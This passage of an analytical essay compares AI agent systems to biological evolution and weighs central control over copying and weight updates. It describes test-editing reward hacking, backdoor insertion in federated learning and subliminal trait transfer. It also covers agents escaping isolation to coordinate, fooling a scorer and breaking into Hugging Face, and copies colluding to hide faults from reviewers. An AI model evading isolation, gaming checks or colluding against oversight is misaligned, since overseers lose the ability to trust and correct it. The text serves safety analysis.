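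Müller and colleagues also report that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, in some cases without authorisation. They argue that this ability could allow an uncontrolled population to begin, though they do not claim that evolution produced it. They add that deception increases the danger, because a system that can influence people might gain opportunities to reproduce.

Boudry disputes the comparison with deception in animals. A moth whose wings imitate something else may survive longer and leave more offspring, but a deployed language model does not become more common by deceiving its user. This is correct as long as nothing from the conversation affects later models or instances, though an agent might also deceive for reasons unrelated to selection. He also objects to the precautionary principle because it tends to ignore the benefits people lose by rejecting a technology.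 He thinks opposition to nuclear power caused many deaths from fossil fuel air pollution.

Boudry and Friederich concede that self-reproducing, superintelligent AI without human supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how close that danger is. Neither side's argument depends on stopping an orchestrator's subagents from requesting help through a developer-controlled server.

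### How much a limit can leak

Whether control must be "absolute and complete" depends partly on what happens to the copies that escape. Let N be the number of unauthorised copies in one generation. On average, each leaves m successors in the next generation, and I new ones get past the controls in every generation. Then

next generation's N = mN + I

If m is below 1, the number settles at

N = I/(1 − m)

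With I = 10 and m = 0.8, the number of copies goes from 10 to 18 to 24.4 and settles at 50, where the 50 copies leave 40 successors and ten new arrivals bring the total back to 50. If m is above 1, the copies multiply even if no more get past the controls.

| m | Unauthorised copies when I = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settle at 20 |
| 0.8 | Settle at 50 |
| 0.95 | Settle at 200 |
| 1 | Increase by 10 every generation |
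| 1.1 | About 11,600 after 50 generations, and still increasing |

A developer can reduce I by making it harder to copy an agent, or reduce m by finding and stopping the copies sooner. Starting from I = 10 and m = 0.8, halving I reduces the final number from 50 to 25, while halving m reduces it to about 17. When m is above 1, halving I only delays the growth, by about seven generations at m = 1.1.

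Control therefore does not have to be perfect to keep the numbers low, provided that m stays below 1 for every kind of copy. An overall average below 1 is not enough, because one kind can still exceed 1 and keep growing. Suppose ten new copies are added in each generation. Nine are of a kind that leaves 0.5 successors, one is of a kind that leaves 1.2, and successors inherit the rate of their kind. The average for new arrivals is only 0.57, but after 20 generations there are about 18 copies of the first kind and 187 of the second.

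Even if every copy begins with m = 0.8, a later change could raise it above 1. In the example that settles at 50, the copies produce 40 successors per generation. If one successor in 1,000 acquires such a change, one appears every 25 generations on average. With m = 0.4, the population settles at about 17 and produces fewer than seven successors per generation, so the average wait is 150 generations. This narrows the warning from Müller and colleagues. A leaky control can hold for a long time, but every surviving copy is another chance for a change that evades it to arise and spread. The wait could be shorter for AI than for organisms because, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out, an agent might improve itself by design.

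The value of m depends on where the copies run. If all unauthorised copies depend on the developer's server, the developer can shut them down together, which reduces m to zero. If copies run on outside machines, the machines' owners or security companies have to find and remove them. In a discussion with readers, Boudry compares these copies with computer viruses and worms, which have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet. He expects a permanent arms race in which neither side wins decisively.

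A large AI model also needs far more computing power than a typical worm, so its copies have fewer places to run and are easier to notice. But an ordinary worm cannot work out a new response when someone blocks it. If an agent could, estimates of m based on past worms would be too low.

### Thresholds for tighter control

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but find it hard to apply without measurable criteria. Regulators would need to know when a system has become evolvable enough to require restrictions on replication. They propose assessing five properties:

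- whether the system can replicate or start instances on its own;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other traits persist and can be inherited;
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting or retraining itself;
- whether rewards, benchmarks, market success or evasion of controls favour some variants;
- whether it has access to an environment, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

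The refunds subagent's job would meet several of these criteria. The subagent can start instances, vary their instructions and edit the shop's files, and the tests could favour some instructions over others. Instructions persist within the job, and whether they persist beyond it depends on what the developer keeps.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of their prompts, memories, tools and model variants. Their proposed requirements for release include a ban on agents acquiring cloud computers on their own, approved variants that the developer can revoke, and shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. A system either meets or fails most of these requirements, so they do not measure how far it is from uncontrolled growth.

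Developers could get such a measure by using lineage records to estimate m. For example, if 100 unauthorised instances had 80 recorded successors, the estimate would be 0.8. But records are most likely to miss the copies that are best at hiding. If another 30 successors had gone undetected, the true m would be 1.1, and the copies would be multiplying even though the records suggested they were dying out.

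## Central control of weight updates

A weight update changes a model without adding agents, so it is not reproduction. It resembles heredity only if later agents receive the change. Suppose the refunds subagent had its own copy of the weights, trained that copy during the job and deleted it at the end. The update would then be like muscle a parent builds through exercise, which the children do not inherit. If the developer instead updates the weights file that every instance runs from, all later instances have the change.

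A developer can allow either training or copying without the other, so a ban on weight updates has to be judged separately from a ban on copying.

### Frozen weights and central training

Training consists of many small corrections. The training program measures the model's error on an example, works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and adjusts every weight to reduce the error:

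new weight = old weight − η × slope

The slope is how much the error rises per unit increase in the weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the correction. With a slope of 2 and an η of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02.

Developers usually keep this process away from the instances that do the work:

1. The developer trains a model and saves its weights in a file.
2. Servers run instances from this file with the weights frozen, or fixed.
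3. The developer saves some records of the work, such as conversations, test results and users' ratings.
4. The developer selects training data, which may include those records, and trains a new version, often starting from the old weights.
5. After testing, the new version replaces the old one on the servers, and every instance started from then on uses it.

In the second step, the refunds subagent is much like a skin cell, since it cannot alter what later instances inherit. The third and fourth steps have no counterpart in an animal with early segregation, whose eggs contain no record of what its skin did. A training set can contain a full record of how the refunds subagent passed its tests.

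### Federated learning

In federated learning, the parts compute the updates themselves. A company might use it to improve a phone keyboard without collecting what people type. The standard procedure, which *FedBlock* (2024) sets out, begins when a central server sends the current model to a random selection of devices, or clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns the changed weights. The server then averages them, giving more influence to clients with more data:

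new weight = Σ (nᵢ/n) × wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight that client i returns, nᵢ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples across the selected clients. If three phones with 100, 100 and 200 examples return weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the new weight is 0.5. The server then sends out the averaged model and the cycle repeats.

An attacker who controls some clients can use this procedure to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model otherwise works normally. The attacker's updates are hard for the server to spot because honest updates also differ from one another. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out that clients hold very different data, which causes these differences.

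Averaging gives some protection. If one of ten clients with equal amounts of data shifts a weight by 1, the average moves by 0.1. But if the server accepts updates of any size, the client can shift its weight by 10 and move the average by 1.

Federated learning is closer to *Hydra* than to an animal whose germline separates early, because the working parts contribute to what the next generation inherits. It also lacks a single-cell bottleneck, which concentrates a mutation in particular bodies that selection can remove. Averaging puts a diluted share of each client's change into every copy of the new model, and because the copies are identical, selection cannot favor one over another. A client can therefore influence every later agent even though the server controls the final update.

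### Training only the orchestrator

One published system comes close to the proposed rule. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that can act as an orchestrator and start subagents to work in parallel. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to high rewards. Only the orchestrator's weights changed. The subagents were frozen versions saved partway through training, and the training program treated their results as information from the environment.

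The team gives two reasons for this design, neither of which is safety. The first is that it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit or blame for a result, since a correct final answer may include a subagent's mistake and a wrong one may include good work by most of the subagents. The second is that training everything together is unstable.

The reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subtasks + quality of the final result

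Without the first term, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. But rewarding it for starting subagents led to what the team calls "spurious parallelism", in which it started many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. The second term discouraged this by rewarding completed subtasks. During training the team gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that eventually only the quality of the result was rewarded.

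The team also measured time by the slowest subagent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which take 10, 20 and 30 steps, the job counts as 31 steps rather than 61. Adding subagents therefore reduces the measured time only if the slowest one finishes in fewer steps.

On broad searches, the system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which falls when an answer misses items or includes wrong ones, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. These results show that using subagents helped, but not whether freezing them did, because the comparison was with a single agent rather than a team whose members all learned. In a separate benchmark, *SwarmBench* (2026), K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other orchestrator tested, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

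One system also does not show what is common in the industry. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other industrial case in which the developer publicly disclosed training an orchestrator this way.

The team froze the subagents for other reasons, but this also prevented training from reinforcing a subagent's habit of editing tests. Training could still reinforce orchestrator behaviour that raised its reward without improving the work, such as spurious parallelism. A reward for finished subtasks could have a similar flaw if it counted a subtask as finished when the subagent had edited the tests. Freezing the subagents therefore does not ensure that the orchestrator learns the right things. Germ–soma separation has a similar limit, because selection still acts within the germ line.

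### Agents that change themselves in use

Some developers are building agents that improve as they work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for cases where this self-improvement has harmful results. The study tested four things that such an agent might change: its model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). Only the first involves a weight update.

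The weight experiments compared models before and after training on tasks the models generated themselves. Safety declined in every model tested, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In two smaller models checked every ten steps over 200 training steps, the decline was gradual. A computer-use agent that chose its own training tasks stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Additional safety training raised one model's safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

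Memory made one coding agent refuse far fewer harmful requests, without any change in its weights. Shao and colleagues had the agent, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a set of programming problems three times and write down strategies. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the rate at which it produced the harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9%.

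In another test, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then abruptly became unsafe by round 60. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models hand-written histories in which one kind of action had usually earned good feedback. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the history against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. None of the seven did so without the history.

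The remaining two routes also left the weights alone:

- Tools: agents built on eight models wrote small programs for one task and reused them in another where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the cases were unsafe. When agents could adopt outside software containing hidden malicious code, even the most cautious model refused only 7.28% of it. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised that model's refusals to 69.0%.
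- Workflow: an automatic search tried 20 revisions of a coding agent's workflow. Using the best-performing version reduced refusals of harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow produced three answers and chose among them, and it tended to choose the most detailed, which could also be the most harmful.

The workflow result counts against the idea that central control is enough. A central search program, not the agents, made the revisions, and it selected a less safe design because it scored designs only on their coding results. However, most of these tests measure whether an agent obeys a harmful request from a user, not whether a subagent defects against the agents it works with.

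Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, looked more directly at rewards for breaking a rule. In their first experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, which reduced their reward by 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, which reduced it by 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. On a hard problem, using the tool therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

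Before the experiment, Han and colleagues trained some agents to use the tool appropriately, using two common methods, DPO and GRPO. They then gave the agents increasing numbers of easy problems and tested them on hard ones. The weights stayed fixed, but each prompt included the agent's earlier decisions and rewards.

| Model | Tool use at start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after five rounds |
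|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The agents' scores fell under Han and colleagues' own scoring, although they describe the change as a shift towards self-interested strategies. The GRPO agent saved about 0.2 units per hard problem by using the tool less, but lost 0.7 units through wrong answers. It seems to have applied to hard problems a habit that helped only on easy ones. Accuracy also fluctuated between rounds, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

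The second experiment examined how behaviour spreads through a group. Eight agents decided at the same time whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, each colluder lost 20%. Agents that did not collude kept their capital. Colluding therefore pays on average for an agent that puts the chance of success above one half. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done and earned.

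When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. The rates then rose over the three rounds. In one group of GRPO-trained agents, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to all eight. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed, and collusion often fell to almost zero.

This game is a mild test of defection because successful colluders take nothing from the others. In another experiment, agents bargained over a price, and those trained with DPO followed their assigned roles through all six rounds. The collusion game still shows how a shared history can spread a behaviour among agents that don't copy themselves or change their weights.

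### Work records as training data

If a developer trains on records of an agent's work, lessons like these can enter the weights of the next version. One common method, rejection sampling, keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. The Kimi Team used it on records from K2.5's reinforcement learning with images and called the result a self-improving data pipeline.

Suppose subagents edit the tests in 10% of 1,000 jobs. Jobs with edited tests always pass, and the others pass half the time. If the developer keeps only the records of passing jobs for training, 100 will have edited tests and 450 won't, so test-editing appears in 18% of the training data. If the next version edits tests that often and the developer repeats the process, the proportion rises to 31%, then 47%, then 64%. This happens without any subagent copying itself, starting another or updating any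 weights, because the central process selects records by whether the tests passed, which favors cheating.

User ratings can have the same effect. If the developer of the customer-service agent trained the next version on highly rated conversations, the habit of granting unreasonable refunds could outlast the memory file where it began.

Before training, a developer could remove every record that shows test-editing. This works only if the behaviour is visible in the records. Experiments with distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), have shown that it is not always visible.

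### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the main experiment and repeat it:

1. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
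2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
4. They train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B. It also occurred when the teacher had acquired its preference through training, and when the student learned from code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

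Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same base model weights. A simplified example shows why this could matter. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its tendency to produce certain numbers is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. The teacher's a is 0.2 higher than the student's, so it has a stronger preference for owls and also produces those numbers more often. Training the student to match the numbers spreads the correction equally, raising a and b by 0.1 each. The student's preference for owls rises by 0.1, although it has seen only numbers. In a different model, where the preference for owls depends on a − b, the same training would leave that preference unchanged.

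Real models have billions of weights, but Cloud and colleagues' mathematical argument is similar. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights partly toward the teacher's.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a nearly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote its numbers, students trained on those numbers picked up almost none of the preference. A shift taken from OLMo, a different model, made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher, which could explain why preferences did not pass between the two.

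Subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to them. With a correction of suitable size, the proportion of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that named wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only when the student had the same standing instructions in training and testing. Without those instructions in the test, the figure was 12.9%. They found no effect when they trained all the weights directly, and concluded that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA.

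Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute this. They obtained the effect while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training text, size or design. Their table of results from number lists compares each student with control students whose teachers had no preference:

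| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
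| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increase is in the probability that the student names the target animal. The effect therefore does not strictly require a shared base model, but with number lists it is usually much weaker without one. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability.

Tang and colleagues also tested a kind of distillation in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next word. They found no consistent advantage when the teacher and student shared a model, and the student acquired the preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. Excluding those names from the training signal sharply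 reduced the effect, so much of this transfer may be less hidden than the transfer through numbers.

A liking for wolves is harmless, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these experiments cannot show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only a tendency to mention the animal. Other work has tested skills and actions. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated questions. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters after training on the answers, but remained far less accurate than the teacher. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that student agents can acquire a teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records that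 contain only safe behaviour, even after related keywords are removed from those records.

Deleting the ten subagents' records in which tests were edited may therefore not be enough. If the developer trains the next version from the same base model on the remaining records, that version might still acquire some of the habit of editing tests. Nobody has shown this for this habit in a commercial system, and the effect depends heavily on how the training is done.

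### Weismann's rule and the routes around it

An AI system would strictly follow Weismann's rule, that changes confined to the soma are not inherited, if subagents had frozen weights and nobody kept their contexts, notes or records. The other arrangements depart from it in different ways:

| Inheritance route | What later agents receive | Comparison with Weismann's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training on work records | Behaviour from the records that the developer selected | The soma's experience changes the germ line, through a central filter |
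| Distillation | The teacher's behaviour, sometimes including traits that its outputs do not show | The same, if the teacher is a working agent, but with a less reliable filter |
| Training on users' ratings | Whatever earned good ratings | The same, with users doing much of the selecting |
| Federated learning | An average of the parts' own updates | The soma writes part of the change itself |
| Notes and shared memory | Text that enters the context of later agents | Inheritance bypasses the germ line, because the weights do not change |

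Training on the subagents' own work breaks Weismann's rule, but training only on material from outside the system would be compatible with it, because new human-written text resembles the outside conditions, such as nutrition, that he thought could alter the germ-plasm.

Freezing the weights blocks none of the first three routes, because in each a central process makes the update. It also doesn't affect notes. A developer who wants the protection of a germ line has to control what the central process learns from and which texts are kept after a job. The strictest version would keep only the subagents' finished work and discard everything else they produced, including anything useful they had learned.

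### A faulty update reaches every instance

Central training also changes how faults are distributed. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault. If 100 agents train separately, one of them is faulty on average, and the others may be able to notice the fault or take over its work. If one central update replaces the weights of all 100, there is a 99% chance that none is faulty and a 1% chance that all of them are. The average number of faulty agents is the same, but if the central update is faulty, no sound agents remain to notice the fault or take over the work.

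Animals are less exposed to shared faults because each parent produces its own gametes, so a new mutation in one egg affects only one offspring. With a single weights file, instances differ only in their contexts, so comparing them may not reveal a fault they all share.

A developer can restore some of the missing variation by introducing a new version gradually. A version that fails badly on one task in 10,000, as in the earlier example, would cause about 100 bad failures in a million tasks. If it handles only 1% of those tasks at first, it would cause one bad failure on average during that stage, with a 63% chance of at least one.

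Developers can also restore the previous version everywhere once they find a fault, which no animal can do. But this restores only the weights. Notes from the faulty instances may still be in shared memory, where the older version will read them, and those instances' outputs may already be in the data for the next round of training.

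## What a subagent could gain by defecting

An AI agent can gain by defecting in at least three ways. Selection can favor its variant, copies or other resources can help it pursue a goal it already has, and it can act from a habit that training rewarded. The fourth premise is that a subagent gains nothing by defecting once only a central process can copy agents, start them or change their weights, but this ban affects each kind of gain differently.

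### Three sources of a payoff

Selection among variants is the gain closest to the biological case. For example, the refunds subagent started extra instances and told them to edit tests, a habit that would spread whether or not any agent intended it. A ban on copying and spawning stops a subagent from multiplying, and a ban on weight updates stops it from writing a habit into the model that later instances run. These bans remove most of the gain, though the central process can still select badly and habits can still spread through notes.

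An agent may also have a goal that copies or other resources would help it reach. Suppose the refunds subagent aims to have its code pass the tests by the end of the job. If it works honestly, its chance of success is 20% alone and 50% with three helpers. If it edits the tests, its chance is 95%. A ban on spawning removes the helpers, but the subagent still has the same goal and can still edit the tests. The advantage of cheating over the best honest method therefore grows from 45 percentage points to 75. The ban would make cheating harder only if the subagent needed helpers to cheat, for instance to hide the edits.

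Training can also have rewarded the behaviour in the past. A model that earned high rewards by editing tests may keep editing them after deployment, when doing so no longer earns a reward. The habit was in the weights before the subagent started, so restrictions on copying or spawning don't remove it. A ban on learning may even preserve it. An animal that no longer gets food for a trick gradually stops performing it, but a model with frozen weights keeps the habit until the central process retrains it.

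| Source of the payoff | What the ban removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among variants | Successors that a subagent makes, starts or trains itself | Selection by the central process, and habits that spread through notes |
| Usefulness for an existing goal | Copies, helpers and self-training as means to the goal | The goal and every other means |
| Reward in earlier training | Nothing | The habit, in every instance of the model |

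### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI also published a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports the results of an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

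The test measured hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the weakness did not give access to the string. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. Tens of thousands ran in parallel, and about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared service that supplied their software. In about five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

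Wijk and colleagues tried to reconstruct the agents' motives from their written reasoning. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task. But they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a string they had not obtained in the intended way. They then put much of their joint effort into finding a way to fool the scorer, which led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers to the tasks.

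The two accounts overlap, because most agents gave several reasons. An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found the following:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
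| A way to reset the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In the same analysis, about 60% of agents joined mainly to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or records. An AI model sorted the reasons, and Wijk and colleagues did not check its work in detail, so the large gaps in the table are more reliable than the small ones.

None of these reasons involves leaving more copies. Most fit the second source of payoff, since the agents were looking for information and resources that would help them pass. The main obstacle they feared was a check that OpenAI had not set up, and they could have passed by submitting the string they had worked out. A developer who removed every real reward for defecting would therefore still face agents that acted on mistaken beliefs about what they could gain.

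### Whether reproduction or weight updates played a part

Neither investigation attributes the attack to agents that copied themselves or changed their own weights. OpenAI's researchers launched the runs, and more agents joined the message board after the researchers launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. An agent could get help without starting another instance, because thousands were already running. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator.

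A ban on copying, spawning and learning would therefore not have blocked the main steps of the attack. Effective isolation would have prevented the agents from working together, but OpenAI had already intended to isolate them.

The agents did pass on information. The one that founded the message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer became the coordinator. Habits of communication spread too. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, others copied it, and by 13 July about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes. Lewontin's three conditions hold for such conventions: they vary, agents adopt some more often than others, and each new mailbox resembles the one its maker copied. But the selection is among conventions, which can spread while the number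 of agents stays the same.

The agents also left behind material that could outlast them. On 19 July, instances of a different internal model found keys and code from the earlier activity in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. This is much like the simulation by Papale and colleagues, in which units that have no offspring still affect what later units do by altering their surroundings.

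Weight updates had shaped the research model behind most of the activity before the test began. Its training was meant to make it persistent and good at working with other agents. OpenAI reviewed this training after the incident and found that it had rewarded some of the behaviour seen in the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. Some also learned to communicate through improvised channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but its more serious forms increased sharply.

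This is evidence for the third source of payoff and strong evidence against the fourth premise. The arrangement recommended in that premise was largely in place, since OpenAI's training process made the updates rather than the agents, yet that process had strengthened the tendency to cheat. OpenAI also found that probing was especially common in training when agents lacked tools or internet access they expected to have. Removing a means without changing the goal may therefore push an agent towards means the developer never considered, as in the refunds subagent example.

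The evidence about training is limited because it comes from OpenAI's review of its own work, made with hindsight, and METR's investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose. A tendency that grew during training may not have caused the attack. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of a commercial product. A learned tendency can therefore depend strongly on context, and a developer may be able to suppress it without retraining.

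The incident is also a poor test of the first source, because the agents were separate participants in an evaluation with no common orchestrator, and there was no sign of a variant spreading by making more agents. A ban on copying could still be valuable where variants do spread this way, which is the danger Müller and colleagues have in mind.

### Relatedness among copies

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same research model, so they resembled clones. Under Hamilton's rule, selection in a body of clones favours a sacrifice whenever the other cells gain more than the cell making it loses. Some agents made seemingly similar sacrifices by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information about the scorer. One received permission for such an experiment only "if you accept permadeath".

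Volunteers often gave up little in these sacrifices, because many had little budget left or believed that they could no longer pass. One that still had a very large budget gave in after other agents pressed it, and reasoned that its own prospects might be "already near zero". Another had invented a way to send information about the scorer to the board after an agent stopped running, but when its own turn came, it removed this mechanism because it judged the risk to its task too high. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless noticed no free-riding, and most agents shared what they found even when this did not help them.

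Hamilton's rule cannot explain this behaviour the way it explains a sterile cell. The rule describes how selection acts on genes over many generations, and these agents did not descend from agents whose sacrifices had left more copies. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and OpenAI thinks they carried the habit over when the tool was unavailable. The agents also faced the same obstacle, so a way past the scorer would have been useful to nearly all of them.

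Cooperation did not require identical weights either, since about 5% of the agents ran on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This share does not show whether an agent was more likely to join if it had the same weights as the others, because it also depends on how many instances of each model OpenAI ran.

Another problem with the comparison to clones is that a somatic cell's clones normally include the germ line, whereas subagents share their weights with one another but not with the people they work for. This makes them more like the sterile cell that serves an unrelated germ line. If likeness produces loyalty, subagents would be loyal to other instances rather than to those people.

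An agent with a 10% chance of passing its own task might give up that chance to find a method that raises the chances of 100 other instances by two percentage points each. If it values their results as much as its own, the trade is worthwhile because it gives up 0.1 expected passes to gain two. An agent that counts only its own result would refuse. The people who set the tasks benefit if the method is an honest solution, but if it involves editing the tests, they receive more faulty work than a selfish agent would have given them.

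Similarity between instances also complicates supervision, because a developer may ask one instance to check another. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. However, OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that the AI reviewer in one of its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. An AI reviewer can be useful, though a developer should not assume that it is independent of the agents it reviews.

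Copies might even collude without exchanging messages. Imagine two instances that each find a fault in the other's work and must decide separately whether to report it. Reporting is worth 1 to an instance. Hiding the fault is worth 3 if the other hides one too, and −1 if it does not. If p is the chance that the other instance also hides the fault, hiding it is better when

3p − (1 − p) > 1

which means that p must be above one half. An instance that expects a stranger to hide the fault with a chance of 20% should report it. But an instance with the same weights might treat its own inclination to hide the fault as evidence that its copy has that inclination too, and put p at 90%. Hiding the fault is then worth 2.6. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason in this way, and the incident does not show that AI agents do, since they relied on messages.

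Instances with the same weights can also disagree, because each acts on its own context as well as its weights. One agent considered the attack malicious and so declined to join. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Some agents overwrote one another's work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began to publish keys so that others could check who had signed a message. Agents with the same training also made different choices in the first round of the collusion game run by Han and colleagues.

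### What counts as one AI individual

When a model has thousands of running instances, whether a subagent has a payoff depends on whether those instances count as separate individuals or as one. The same question arises with Pando, a stand of aspen in Utah whose roughly 47,000 trunks are genetically identical and grow from a single root system. Each trunk can pass for a separate tree, since felling one does not bring down the others, but by its genes and roots Pando is one organism.

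If each instance is an individual, a subagent can gain only what it gets before it stops, and a ban on copying keeps it from multiplying. If the individual is the model's single set of weights, starting another instance is more like a tree growing another trunk than having a child. A subagent then loses little by stopping, as long as other instances continue what it was doing. If the orchestrator runs on the same weights, allowing only the orchestrator to start instances leaves the decision to another part of the same individual, which the subagents may find easy to persuade. A rule enforced by ordinary software or by a person would not have this weakness.

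Third, the individual could be a character, a fairly stable pattern of aims and ways of responding that a model produces in a given context. Text can carry this pattern from one instance to the next, or to a different model, so guarding the weights file would not stop it from spreading, and retraining the model might not end it.

The agents in the July incident fit none of these descriptions neatly. They gave themselves names and distinguished themselves from what they called exact duplicates, as separate individuals might. But they also passed unfinished work to those duplicates and described the whole group as a collective. A developer therefore cannot infer the number of separate interests from the number of instances.

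### Cancer as disconnection

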